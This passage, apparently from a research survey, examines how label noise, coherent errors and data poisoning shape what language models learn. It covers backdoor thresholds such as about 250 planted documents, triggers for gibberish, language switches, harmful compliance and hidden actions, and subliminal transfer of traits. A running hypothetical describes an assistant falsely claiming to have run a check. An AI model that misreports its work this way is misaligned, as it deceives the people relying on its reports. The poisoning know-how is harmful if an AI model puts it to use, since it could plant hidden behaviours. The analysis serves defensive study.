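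Behavioural tests detected the problem only at much higher shares of bad advice. When other language models judged the model's answers to open-ended questions on many subjects, they flagged a meaningful share only if all the training advice was bad. An automated search then found prompts that were better at eliciting misbehaviour, often by asking the model to choose between specific options, raising the stakes or giving it an excuse to relax safety standards. These prompts revealed misbehaviour when 50% of the advice was bad, but not at 5% or 10%.

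The result shows how much a behavioural test depends on its questions, but it is weaker evidence of a hidden behaviour than Liu and Lu's. Their filtered network gave correct answers, so the rule inside it clearly worked. A shift in activations could reflect a change in vocabulary, tone or confidence rather than a hidden behaviour. The distance also doesn't measure direction, so the 5% model may not have moved towards the 100% model. Two models trained only on good advice would differ somewhat if they saw the examples in a different order, and the 28% is hard to interpret without knowing the size of that difference. The experiment was small and exploratory, with one kind of bad advice and two related models.

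The behaviour may also have been rare rather than hidden. At the lowest dose, a model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give bad medical advice about 5% of the time. A tester would need to ask 59 medical questions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and questions on other subjects might never trigger it.

Changing the activations directly would be a better test. A researcher could measure how the 5% model's activations differ from the good-advice model's, then enlarge that difference while the 5% model answers questions. If the model began to give harmful advice, the difference would be a weak form of the behaviour, but if only its tone changed, the difference would be poor evidence that it had learned to give bad advice.

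## Errors that follow a consistent pattern

Random errors average out because they push a network's weights in unrelated directions. A wrong rule applied consistently pushes the weights in the same direction each time, so its effect builds up, as the correct rule's effect does. Suppose half the clerks who label handwritten digits believe that a seven with a crossbar is a four. About half the labels for crossed sevens will be "4" and half will be "7", whether there are 100 labels or a million. More data reduces the chance variation but doesn't break the tie. If those clerks had picked digits at random instead, "7" would have about 55% of the labels and every other digit about 5%.

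A network that learns the clerks' rule will also misread crossed sevens it has never seen.

### Right and wrong answers to the same problem

Krestnikov compared random and coherent errors by training small language models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In the random version, the wrong solution contained an arbitrary mistake in one step, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In the coherent version, the wrong solutions to all problems of the same type used the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

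The obvious test is whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one. But this test favours the correct solution whenever there are many possible mistakes. If a problem has ten possible wrong answers, a model with no preference for the truth could give the correct answer 50% and each wrong one 5%, and the correct answer would win every comparison. Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced, 12 per problem on average, and added up their probabilities:

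share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + the sum of P over all wrong solutions]

A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score exactly 50%, however many wrong solutions there were.

In a model with 86 million weights, the correct solution had a share of 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against a coherent false rule. The coherent wrong solutions were slightly shorter than the correct ones, and shorter texts are more probable. When the two solutions were equally long, the correct solution's share against the coherent rule was 49.3%. The model therefore modestly favoured correct solutions over random errors, but did not favour them over a coherent false rule.

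The preference for correct solutions persisted when random errors became more common. With four different random errors for each correct solution, a model that matched frequencies would give the correct one 20%, but the 86-million-weight model gave it 36.1%.

When the 86-million-weight models wrote their own solutions, always choosing the likeliest next character, they solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with coherent ones. Part of this gap arises because random errors spread their probability over many answers, so the correct answer can be the likeliest without having most of the probability.

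### Errors that a model can predict

Krestnikov proposed that models favour whichever set of answers has the shorter description. If so, the more information a false rule takes to state, the more probability it should lose to the correct rule. Two experiments seemed to support this, but Krestnikov withdrew the claim after adding up all the wrong answers.

One experiment used several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the correct solution's success rate in pairwise comparisons from 47% to 79%, but its share of the total probability stayed at about 48%. The other experiment used a single false rule that required the model to remember a table of numbers. As the table grew from one number to 64, the correct solution's share against the one wrong answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%. Its share against all the answers the table could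 have produced fell slightly, to 51.3%. The model had not learned the table, so it spread its probability over many wrong answers.

Krestnikov also withdrew two claims. The first was that correct solutions do worse than chance against coherent errors, a result that the difference in length accounted for. The second was that models of every size prefer correct solutions to random errors. On the main corpus, only the 86-million-weight model showed this preference. The measure is unreliable for smaller models, which give a lot of probability to answers that never appeared in training. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million weights gave the correct answer a share of only 64.1%, even though its training data contained no errors.

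A further experiment suggests that the deciding factor is whether the model can predict the error. Krestnikov kept the list of possible wrong answers fixed and changed the method of choosing among them for the corpus. In the version that was easiest to learn, the wrong answer was the correct product plus a number from a ten-entry table, and the last digit of one number in the problem determined which entry was added. The models had between 418 million and 3.08 billion weights.

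| How the corpus chose its wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By the sum of two or three digits (418 and 474 million weights only) | 47.6–49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.1–44.7% |
| One false rule throughout | 49.3–50.7% |

Models of these sizes gave the correct answer more than 96% of the probability when trained without errors, so the measure can explain little of the difference. But a share below 50% does not prove that a model favoured the false answers. In the 474-million-weight model, the correct answer had about 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the digit selected. Together, the two figures imply that the correct answer had roughly 43% of the total, the selected wrong answer 24%, and all other wrong answers about a third. A model that had fully learned the selection rule would have given those other answers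 almost no probability. The model may therefore have partly learned the errors and become less sure of the correct answer. Krestnikov could not separate these explanations, and the random and one-digit corpora also contained different problems.

The finding that models do not filter out coherent errors has one exception. When the table had a single entry, the false rule added the same number to the first product in every problem. Although this rule was perfectly consistent, the correct answer had a share of 55.6% at 86 million weights and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov notes that the rule left the rest of each solution correct, but has no tested explanation. Perhaps correct multiplications elsewhere in the corpus counted as evidence against the false one. If so, a consistent error would be harder to learn when it contradicts a rule that the same documents otherwise follow.

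### When the consistent rule is in the minority

An unwanted behaviour will usually be rarer than its alternatives. Krestnikov varied the proportions of correct and coherent wrong solutions with the 3.5-million-weight model. When 40% of the problems had correct solutions and 60% had coherent wrong ones, the model ranked the wrong solution higher in 72% of pairs. When 20% were correct and 80% were wrong, it did so in 90% of pairs.

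Correct solutions also follow a consistent rule, so these results suggest what happens to any consistent rule that is in the minority. The rarer rule ranked higher in 28% of pairs when it made up 40% of the data, and in 10% when it made up 20%. These figures don't measure how much probability each solution received. A model that matched the proportions in the data exactly would give the rarer rule 40% or 20% of the probability, so it would rank that rule second in every pair. Krestnikov's shares of about 50% for equal mixtures suggest that language models roughly match the proportions of two coherent rules, but there are no such measurements for the unequal mixtures.

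As with random errors, the effect depends on how the model chooses its answers. If a rule produced 20% of the training data, a classifier that always gives its most probable answer may never follow that rule, but a language model that samples from its probabilities could follow it about one time in five.

A prompt can raise that figure. Suppose 20% of the documents follow a false rule, and informal wording is nine times as common in those documents as in the rest. Informal wording then changes the odds of the false rule from 1:4 to 9:4. A model that had learned this association would follow the false rule about 69% of the time when a user wrote informally. Krestnikov did not test such prompts, but training a language model to predict text from its context favours learning any association of this kind.

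In the running example, suppose 1,000 documents show an assistant reporting on a check, where 750 of the reports are true and 250 make the same false claim. A model that matched these proportions would make the false claim in about a quarter of these situations, and more often in conversations that resembled the 250 documents. A developer who looked only at the model's most likely answers could miss the behaviour completely.

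### How many exceptions a rule can survive

The linguist Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle, a theory of how children learn language, predicts that a learner who has met N different examples can learn a rule only if at most N/ln N of them break it. Yang reasons that a speaker checks a list of known exceptions before applying a rule, so with too many exceptions it is quicker to memorise every case. For 16 examples, the limit is 5.77. In one experiment, 14-month-old infants learned a word-order rule from 16 sentences when five were exceptions, but not when six were.

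Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026), in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, tested this prediction on BabyBERTa, a small language model designed to learn from about as much language as a young child hears. They trained many copies from scratch on two artificial rules. For the word-order rule, each sentence had three made-up words followed by the same words reordered. Most sentences followed ABC–BAC, and the exceptions followed ABC–ACB. The other rule was that a string of 16 binary digits should begin with a 1.

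In both experiments, accuracy declined gradually as exceptions became more common, with no significant drop at Yang's limit. The model often did well with more exceptions than the principle allows. Repetition also helped, although the principle counts only distinct examples. Training ten times on 4,000 sentences worked about as well as training four times on 10,000.

The binary rule is a better test of competition between two patterns than the word-order rule, because the model had seen both patterns in training. Friedman and colleagues compared strings starting with 1 to otherwise identical strings starting with 0. For the word-order rule, they compared the main pattern to one that had never appeared in training.

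The gradual decline may partly reflect how briefly the models trained. If 30% of strings are exceptions, the signal share is 0.4 and, by the majority-vote formula, 58 labels are enough for a 1% chance of failure. A set of 500 strings is therefore more than enough to show which digit is more common. But ten passes through it in batches of 16 take only about 310 training steps, and longer training might have produced a sharper change near 50%.

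When the rule being learned is an unwanted behaviour, the truthful documents are the exceptions. Yang's limit for 1,000 documents is about 145 exceptions, so the 750 truthful ones would prevent a learner from picking up the false claim as a rule. These experiments give no reason to expect such a cut-off in a language model.

### What label-noise experiments can settle

People who disagree about the risks of advanced AI have also argued over what the label-noise results mean for models trained on human ratings, where the raters may share the same blind spots. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue posted on the forum LessWrong, the optimist, Simplicia, points out that networks can learn handwritten digits from twenty noisy labels for each correct one. She asks why biased ratings should then lead to disaster rather than slightly worse performance. The pessimist, Doomimir, argues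 that raters will make mistakes, so training favours a model that works out what they will approve of over one that does what they want.

Commenters critical of the optimistic view replied that in Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, the correct label was always at least as common as any wrong one, and that accuracy collapsed when the two were equally common. If most raters make the same mistake about some kind of case, these results predict that a network will learn the mistake.

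A network can learn a systematic labelling error without losing accuracy. If a fifth of all ones are labelled as sevens, the network can learn that proportion exactly and still answer "1", because a classifier reports only its top choice. Accuracy barely changed as such errors became more common, but this does not show that networks ignored them. In some experiments, accuracy fell well before the wrong label became as common as the right one, which this account does not predict. The extra data that noisier labels require could explain those earlier losses.

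The critics have the better argument about what the digit experiments show. As Angluin and Laird's example showed, an average error rate can hide cases in which most labels are wrong. Suppose raters judge 95% of all answers correctly but approve 80% of the assistant's false claims to have run a check, because they cannot see whether it did. Approvals of these claims exceed rejections by 60 percentage points, and collecting more ratings only makes that majority clearer. Averaging the ratings would remove the influence of the few raters who noticed the problem.

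But the digit experiments used networks trained from scratch. A large pretrained model may already have learned the right answer, or at least concepts that make it easy to find. The defender cited experiments that more directly address whether such a model would still copy its supervisor's mistakes.

### Strong models with weak supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models as stand-ins for fallible human supervisors. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels. They measured how much of the possible improvement the larger model, or student, achieved:

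gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

In one image experiment, the supervisor had an accuracy of 56.6%. A classifier built on a stronger network reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on the supervisor's labels. If it had copied the supervisor perfectly, including its errors, it would also have scored 56.6%, but it recovered 41.5% of the gap between 56.6% and 74.9%.

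The language-model results depended heavily on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% when the supervisor was nearly as strong as they were. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%. This task is closest to the forum dispute, because developers use such predictions as rewards in training.

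Burns and colleagues found clear signs that students copied their supervisors' mistakes. Students often agreed with their supervisors at a higher rate than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they shared some wrong answers. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. The student had not yet repeated any examples, so it was not memorising them individually and was probably learning the supervisor's pattern of errors. Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but choosing that moment requires correct labels.

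Larger students, however, agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to imitate those mistakes. Burns and colleagues also added a loss term that rewards a student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

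Both sides of the forum dispute used these results. One critic estimated from the published graphs that a supervisor was right about 60% of the time, and that a student agreed with about 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. By these estimates, the student would get 34% of all questions wrong, and on 28% of all questions its wrong answer would match the supervisor's. The critic concluded that copying the supervisor's mistakes was the main obstacle to better performance. Another reader objected that hard questions are hard for both models, so the models would share many mistakes even if both had trained on correct labels.

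The objection is sound, and the gap recovered is a better measure because it compares each student with the same model trained on correct labels. If GPT-4 recovers half of the gap, the other half is lost because of the weak labels. That is a large loss, but GPT-4 is still far from purely imitating those labels.

The result may also depend on the kind of mistake. Burns and colleagues ran simplified experiments with random errors, errors that the student could easily reproduce, and a mixture of the two. Students performed better when the errors were harder to imitate. The researchers warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting human judgements, so human mistakes may be easier to copy than those of a small language model.

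### Which mistakes a student inherits

Later theory tries to predict which errors a student will copy.

 *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier work in which a student improves on its supervisor because it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the usual form of a related result:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

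The misfit measures how far the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder that is zero in the ideal case. A student that reproduces every label has a misfit of zero, so the formula does not guarantee any improvement.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse students that fit a linear rule to fixed features. They split a supervisor's squared error into a part that the student's features can represent and a part that they cannot. In the simplest case, the student learns all of the representable part and none of the rest. Its total error is then the representable part plus A, the error it would make even with perfect labels. The student therefore has a lower error than its supervisor only if the part its features cannot represent is larger than A.

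A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate its student will be. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two groups of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The difference depends only on whether the supervisors' largest errors lie in a direction that the student can represent. Li and Cai also construct two situations with identical unlabelled data and supervisor predictions. In one, the student's error is 3 lower than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 1 higher. A developer could not tell these situations apart with any amount of unlabelled data, and would need some labels known to be correct.

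A student can fail to copy an error even when it is able to represent it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists explanations that include stronger regularisation (a penalty on complicated solutions) and stopping training before the student has absorbed the errors. The paper also studies the effect of the number of examples the supervisor labels. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly.

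Systematic errors remain a problem in this later work. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students still do worse than models trained on correct labels, and cites theory in which students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct these. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers supervisors and data that share a bias, such as a misleading link between the label and a demographic group. As a remedy, it proposes retraining the student on the examples the student is most confident about. This could help if the student is confident for good reasons, but it could also reinforce a bias the student has already learned.

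A capable language model can easily represent the habit of claiming to have run a check it never ran, so limited capacity would not stop it from learning the habit. What the model has already learned about honest reporting might slow this down, especially if training is short. But if raters consistently approve the false claim, each further rating reinforces it.

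## When a fixed number of examples is enough

The 250 documents in the running example are one in 4,000 of those in the corpus, but their share among documents of the same kind, the local signal share, can be far higher. Suppose all 250 mention a testing program called Marlow, which appears nowhere else in the corpus, and in each of them an assistant falsely claims to have run it. No other document shows an assistant behaving differently when Marlow comes up, so the local signal share is close to 1, however large the corpus is.

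At a share of 1, the majority-vote formula predicts that about ten documents are enough. Adding a million more documents would not change this unless some of them mentioned Marlow, just as adding images of pure static barely diluted the signal in photographs.

The 250 documents would mainly teach a narrow behaviour, though, because they are stronger evidence about Marlow than about checks in general, where every ordinary report on a check competes with them. The 250 false claims are enough to outweigh 750 random reports in a million documents. But a corpus of 100 million documents with the same proportion of random reports would contain 75,000 of them, and the formula would require about 840 false claims. A fixed number is enough only if the number of competing documents does not grow with the corpus.

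### Why the amount of clean data can drop out

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved a result of this kind for classifiers. In their spam filter example, an attacker takes some spam emails, adds a mark that no genuine email contains, and labels them "not spam". If the filter adds up a weight for each feature of an email, the mark's weight has no effect on unmarked emails. The learner can therefore set that weight to fit the marked emails without making new mistakes on the others.

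If the filter may still catch a fraction ε of marked spam, the number of planted emails that is enough is on the order of

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε

Here δ is the allowed chance of failure and d measures how varied the candidate rules are. The formula does not include the number of clean emails. There must be enough of them to teach the filter its ordinary task, but adding more beyond that does not protect it.

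The formula does not explain the figure of 250. Since d usually grows with the size of a model, larger models could need more planted examples under the bound. The proof also assumes a learner that fits every training example, but a language model is trained on most of its pretraining text only once and cannot reproduce most of it.

### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues tested the effect of corpus size by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights and were trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and text amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the text at random, and ran each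 setup with three random seeds.

With 250 or 500 planted documents, the trigger made models of every size produce gibberish, raising perplexity by more than 200, well above the threshold of 50. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

These results don't rule out that larger models need somewhat more planted documents. The smallest model could have needed just over 100 and the largest 250, a factor of 2.5. If all the text had competed with the planted documents, the square-root law would have predicted a factor of about 4.7.

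Anthropic, which took part in the study, published descriptions of the learning curves that narrow down how many planted documents were needed. The smallest models, with 600 million weights, began to produce gibberish after seeing roughly 150 to 250 of them, while the two largest sizes began after about 100 to 125. The largest models needed no more documents than the smallest, and perhaps fewer.

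Larger models may learn more from each example, which could hide some harm from dilution. The extra runs help to separate the two effects. In these, a model with 600 million weights showed the behaviour after a similar number of planted documents whether it read half the usual amount of text, the usual amount or double. This is good evidence that clean text did not dilute the signal, but it covers a fourfold range of text rather than a twentyfold one.

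The spacing between planted documents also made little difference. In the 13-billion-parameter model with 250 planted documents, one arrived about every billion tokens. With 500, they arrived twice as often, but learning accelerated after nearly the same number of them. The model seems to have lost little of what it learned from one document before the next arrived.

### The same pattern in other training

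Souly and colleagues also resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen.

They then taught the same switch to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 question-answer pairs. At all three sizes, the success rate passed 80% with somewhere between 50 and 90 planted pairs.

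In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The datasets again ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Their fitted formula implies that the largest dataset required only about three more planted examples than the smallest, but they warn that many other formulas could fit the same results.

Each dataset in the Llama experiment had equal numbers of planted examples and refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger. All the other examples were harmless, and the team enlarged datasets by adding only harmless examples. The result is evidence that unrelated examples do not dilute the signal, but the experiment did not test the effect of adding thousands of extra refusals.

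### Separate steps and later training

The number of planted examples is an imperfect measure of how much signal a model needs. In the Pythia experiments, planted examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch, and the model needed more of them when they were packed more densely. In a further test with batches made up entirely of planted examples, the behaviour took hold after four batches, which is about 4,100 examples but only four updates to the weights.

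Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of gradient steps on the planted data. This is probably because similar examples in one batch push the weights in much the same direction, while the training method limits how far the weights move in one step. When the examples are rare, the number of steps that include them is close to the number of examples. In the running example, the 250 documents would fall into about 235 different batches of 512, which is nearly one step per document.

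When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate (which controls the size of each training step) to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of planted examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. A figure such as 250 therefore depends on the training settings as well as on the behaviour.

A model can also lose the behaviour after learning it. Pythia's switch to German slowly became less reliable over at least 1,700 further steps on clean text. After Llama learned its behaviour at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples removed it almost completely. Training against the behaviour worked faster. About 100 examples of answering German questions in English reduced the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%.

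These behaviours were all simple. Producing gibberish takes no skill, and GPT-3.5 Turbo could already write German. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for more complex behaviours or for models with more than 13 billion weights.

### Triggers that also occur in ordinary text

If the amount of clean text doesn't matter because clean text lacks the trigger, it should matter when the trigger is a common word. *BFClass* (Li, Mekala and colleagues, 2021) tested this with BERT, an early language model, trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. The researchers planted training reviews that contained a chosen word and were labelled "positive". They then looked for the smallest share of planted reviews that would make the classifier call at least 90% of test reviews positive after the word was added to them.

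This share rose almost linearly with the word's frequency. According to the lower limit that Li and colleagues fitted, a very rare word required at least about 0.15% of the training reviews, and a word found in 10% of reviews required at least about 1.1%.

The effect runs in the direction the local signal share predicts, but it follows a straight line, whereas the square-root law predicts a curve. The straight line means that, for common words, the planted reviews had to make up a roughly constant share of all the reviews containing the word. The mismatch with the square-root law probably comes from how success was tested. The law describes when a learner can detect that the word favours the label "positive". To change the verdict on a negative review, the association must also be strong enough to outweigh everything else in the review, and more data makes a weak association more certain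 without making it stronger.

The group of inputs that a model treats as the same kind can be narrower than all inputs containing a particular word. When Li and colleagues planted the word "director" in 0.5% of the reviews, the attack succeeded 22.9% of the time if the word appeared in random places and 99.6% if it was always in the same place. Few ordinary reviews have "director" in that place, so the local signal share was much higher when the position was fixed.

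A planted example also has less effect when something else in it already explains the label. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) compared planted reviews with correct and incorrect labels. A model can predict that a glowing review is positive from its other words, so the trigger adds little. If a hostile review is labelled "positive", the trigger is the best available predictor of that label. Attacks with incorrect labels needed at least 25 times fewer planted examples to work as well as attacks with correct labels.

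### Whether learned features explain the constant count

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on neural networks' ability to learn new features. In its model, the inputs form two clusters, one for each class. An attacker takes a share s of the inputs in one class, shifts them a distance t in a chosen direction, and gives them the other class's label. The shift is the trigger, and t is its strength.

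Consider first a network whose features stay fixed, so that it can only learn a linear rule. For a small share of planted inputs, training tilts the rule in the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to st. A new input with the trigger lies a distance t further along that direction, so its score changes in proportion to

st × t = st²

To keep this effect constant as s falls, t has to grow as s^(−1/2).

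Seddik and Seddik represent feature learning by adding a quadratic neuron, which squares an input's position along one direction. If that direction matches the trigger, training gives the neuron a weight proportional to st². A new input with the trigger makes the squared position grow in proportion to t², so the change in its score is proportional to

st² × t² = st⁴

With learned features, the required trigger strength grows only as s^(−1/4). If s becomes 100 times smaller, the trigger must be about 3.2 times as strong (100^(1/4)), compared with 10 times as strong (√100) with fixed features.

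Seddik and Seddik checked these predictions on simulated data, some of it modelled on standard image datasets, for values of s between 1% and 36%. The measured exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4. In a simulation based on MNIST, with s at 1% and t at 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the quadratic neuron and 15% without it.

The theory explains only part of the constant count that Souly and colleagues found, although it was presented as a mechanism for it. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every model size. If the trigger's strength t is fixed, st² and st⁴ stay constant only if the poisoned share s does, so both versions of the theory predict that an attack needs a fixed share. But s fell by a factor of about 22 between the smallest and largest models. To compensate, the trigger would have needed to be about 4.7 times as strong with fixed features and 2.2 times as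 strong with learned ones. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't directly predict a number of examples.

A better explanation is that the required strength, t, is proportional to how much clean inputs vary in the trigger's direction. This follows from Seddik and Seddik's formula, although their discussion describes the relationship the wrong way round. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) likewise proves, for one standard type of linear model, that triggers work best in the direction where the data vary least. If clean inputs do not vary at all in the trigger's direction, the required strength falls to zero, and even a tiny share is enough.

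Manoj and Blum studied triggers that clean text never contains, a case that does not depend on feature learning. The trigger's absence from clean text is therefore a better explanation for the fixed number of examples than the change from s^(−1/2) to s^(−1/4). Learned features may matter more when the trigger resembles something in ordinary data.

Strengthening the trigger also helps only up to a point. Flynn and colleagues varied its strength in the training data but kept it fixed in the test. As the training trigger got stronger, success rose to a peak and then declined, both in linear models and in an image network with 5% planted examples. Very strong triggers make planted examples so easy to classify that they barely change the weights. Seddik and Seddik used the same strength in training and testing, so their result does not contradict this one.

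### Why other experiments needed more

Some behaviours took far more than 250 examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with four billion weights in 161 runs to take a hidden action after a trigger. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 planted examples, whatever their share of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied preference data, in which people mark the better of two answers. They had to alter about 5% of the comparisons before a trigger made the final chatbot unsafe. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden action during pretraining and tested whether it survived later training on clean data. With 2,500 planted documents in 100 billion tokens, the action appeared at least once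 in 32 attempts for 1.4% of prompts. With about 500,000 documents, the figure was 20%.

| Behaviour and training stage | Planted examples needed | Range of dataset sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, pretraining | Between 100 and 250 | More than 20-fold |
| Change of language, fine-tuning | 50 to 90 | 100-fold |
| Hidden action, fine-tuning | About 750 to 1,000 | About 4-fold |
| Unsafe answers, preference data | About 2,100 (5%) | Not varied |
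| Hidden action, pretraining and later clean training | No clear threshold | Not varied |

Rando and Tramèr's experiment could not show whether the apparent 5% threshold depends on the share of altered comparisons or on their number, because the dataset size was fixed and 5% always meant about 2,100 comparisons. They suggest that the share matters more, because training twice on the data with 3% altered worked less well than training once with 5% altered. But the second pass repeats the same examples, and a model may learn less from those than from new ones. Hu and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation, and its result at each of the lower doses comes from a single run.

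Competing data probably explains some of the difference. All of Rando and Tramèr's comparisons came from a collection about harmlessness, so the unaltered ones taught the model to prefer safe answers to the same kind of request. Most pretraining text, by contrast, has nothing to do with a rare trigger. When Rando and Tramèr altered comparisons about only one harmful topic, 3% was enough for that topic, which fits this explanation because the altered comparisons made up a larger share of the data on that topic.

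The behaviour also had to pass through more stages. With preference data, a separate reward model first learns to grade answers, and the chatbot then learns from its grades. Altering 212 comparisons, or 0.5%, was enough to reduce the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73.3% to 42.5%, but the chatbot needed about ten times as many to learn the behaviour. In Hu and colleagues' work, the extra obstacle was later training on clean data, so their low success rate with 2,500 documents does not mean that the model initially learned little from them.

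Fine-tuning took 50 to 90 examples to teach a change of language and 750 to 1,000 to teach a hidden action. The hidden action is more complicated, since the model has to add a specific command to its normal work. That may explain some of the difference, but the experiments also used different models and training settings, and the learning rate alone changed the number of examples GPT-3.5 Turbo needed by a factor of 4.5. To measure the effect of complexity, researchers would have to vary the behaviour while keeping everything else the same.

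*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean examples of the same task can create a reliable backdoor from planted examples that do not create one on their own, so clean examples do not always counteract planted ones.

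## How clean data and apparently random data can teach a trait

The label-noise calculations assume that random-looking data favours no rule, and that clean data either competes with planted examples or is irrelevant to them. Experiments on language models contradict both assumptions. Lists of numbers that look meaningless to people can teach a model a preference for owls, and the backdoors that Clarke and colleagues created depended on clean examples.

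### Number lists that pass on a preference

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the first of these effects and named it subliminal learning. It occurs in distillation, where one model (the student) trains on the output of another (the teacher). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The teacher gets a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, such as "You love cats". It then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter removes any answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators. The student, a copy of the original model, trains on 10,000 of these lists without seeing the instruction. It then names cats far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

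The instruction changes the teacher's activations even while the teacher is writing numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) averaged this change over many prompts to get a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that researchers can add to a model's activations to alter its behaviour. Adding the vector makes the model favour cats. It also makes some digits slightly more or less likely, because of how that model's weights happen to process numbers. A student with the same weights can match those digit frequencies by shifting its own activations in the same direction, which also makes it favour cats.

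Several tests support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the lists, the student picked up almost none of the preference. A teacher given the vector but no instruction passed the preference on. Undoing the student's shift along its own learned direction removed more than half of its new preference, so one vector explains much, but not all, of the effect.

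The account also explains why the student needs the same starting weights. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (*Beyond Owls*, 2026) note that in Cloud's experiments a love of owls passed between copies of one model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In a model with different weights, the same preference is linked to different quirks in the digits. Blank and colleagues found that a model's own vectors helped it predict number lists written under the matching instruction, but that the OLMo model's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

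The number lists therefore contain a consistent signal and are not random noise in the sense used so far. But only a model whose weights are closely related to those of the model that generated the lists is likely to learn the trait from them.

### Why the transfer takes thousands of lists

Small sets of number lists might lack the information needed to teach a trait, or the random choice of digits might obscure that information. To find out which, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, gave a teacher a known vector and trained students that could learn only a vector. One student trained on the numbers the teacher wrote and fell well short of recovering the vector, even with tens of thousands of lists. Another trained on the same lists with the teacher's full probabilities for every next token, and recovered the vector almost exactly from a few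 hundred lists.

A few hundred lists therefore contain enough information, but label noise obscures it, because each number is one random draw from the teacher's probabilities. Chen and colleagues split the vector into components along different directions. Let δ be the size of one component and λ the sensitivity of the number predictions to a change in that direction. The average gradient over N tokens then contains a signal of λδ and a random error with a variance of about λ/N. To recover δ, training in effect has to divide by λ, which leaves an error with a variance of about

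1/(Nλ)

This error is small compared with the component only when N is much larger than 1/(λδ²). The inverse-square law therefore holds here too, with an extra factor of 1/λ, which is large for directions that hardly affect numbers.

Training recovers those directions last, and by then it may amplify error more than it adds signal. With 500 lists, the student was closest to the teacher's vector after 100 steps. After 1,000 steps, its error was about 2.8 times that of a student that had learned nothing. With 8,000 lists, the best stopping point was step 880. Drawing more lists from the same 500 prompts helped as much as using new prompts, as expected if more data helps mainly by averaging out the random draws.

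Label-noise theory thus explains well how much data is needed to teach a trait, once we know that the numbers contain a signal. But the student models in Chen and colleagues' work could learn only a single vector, and ordinary fine-tuning may behave differently.

### What weakens the transfer

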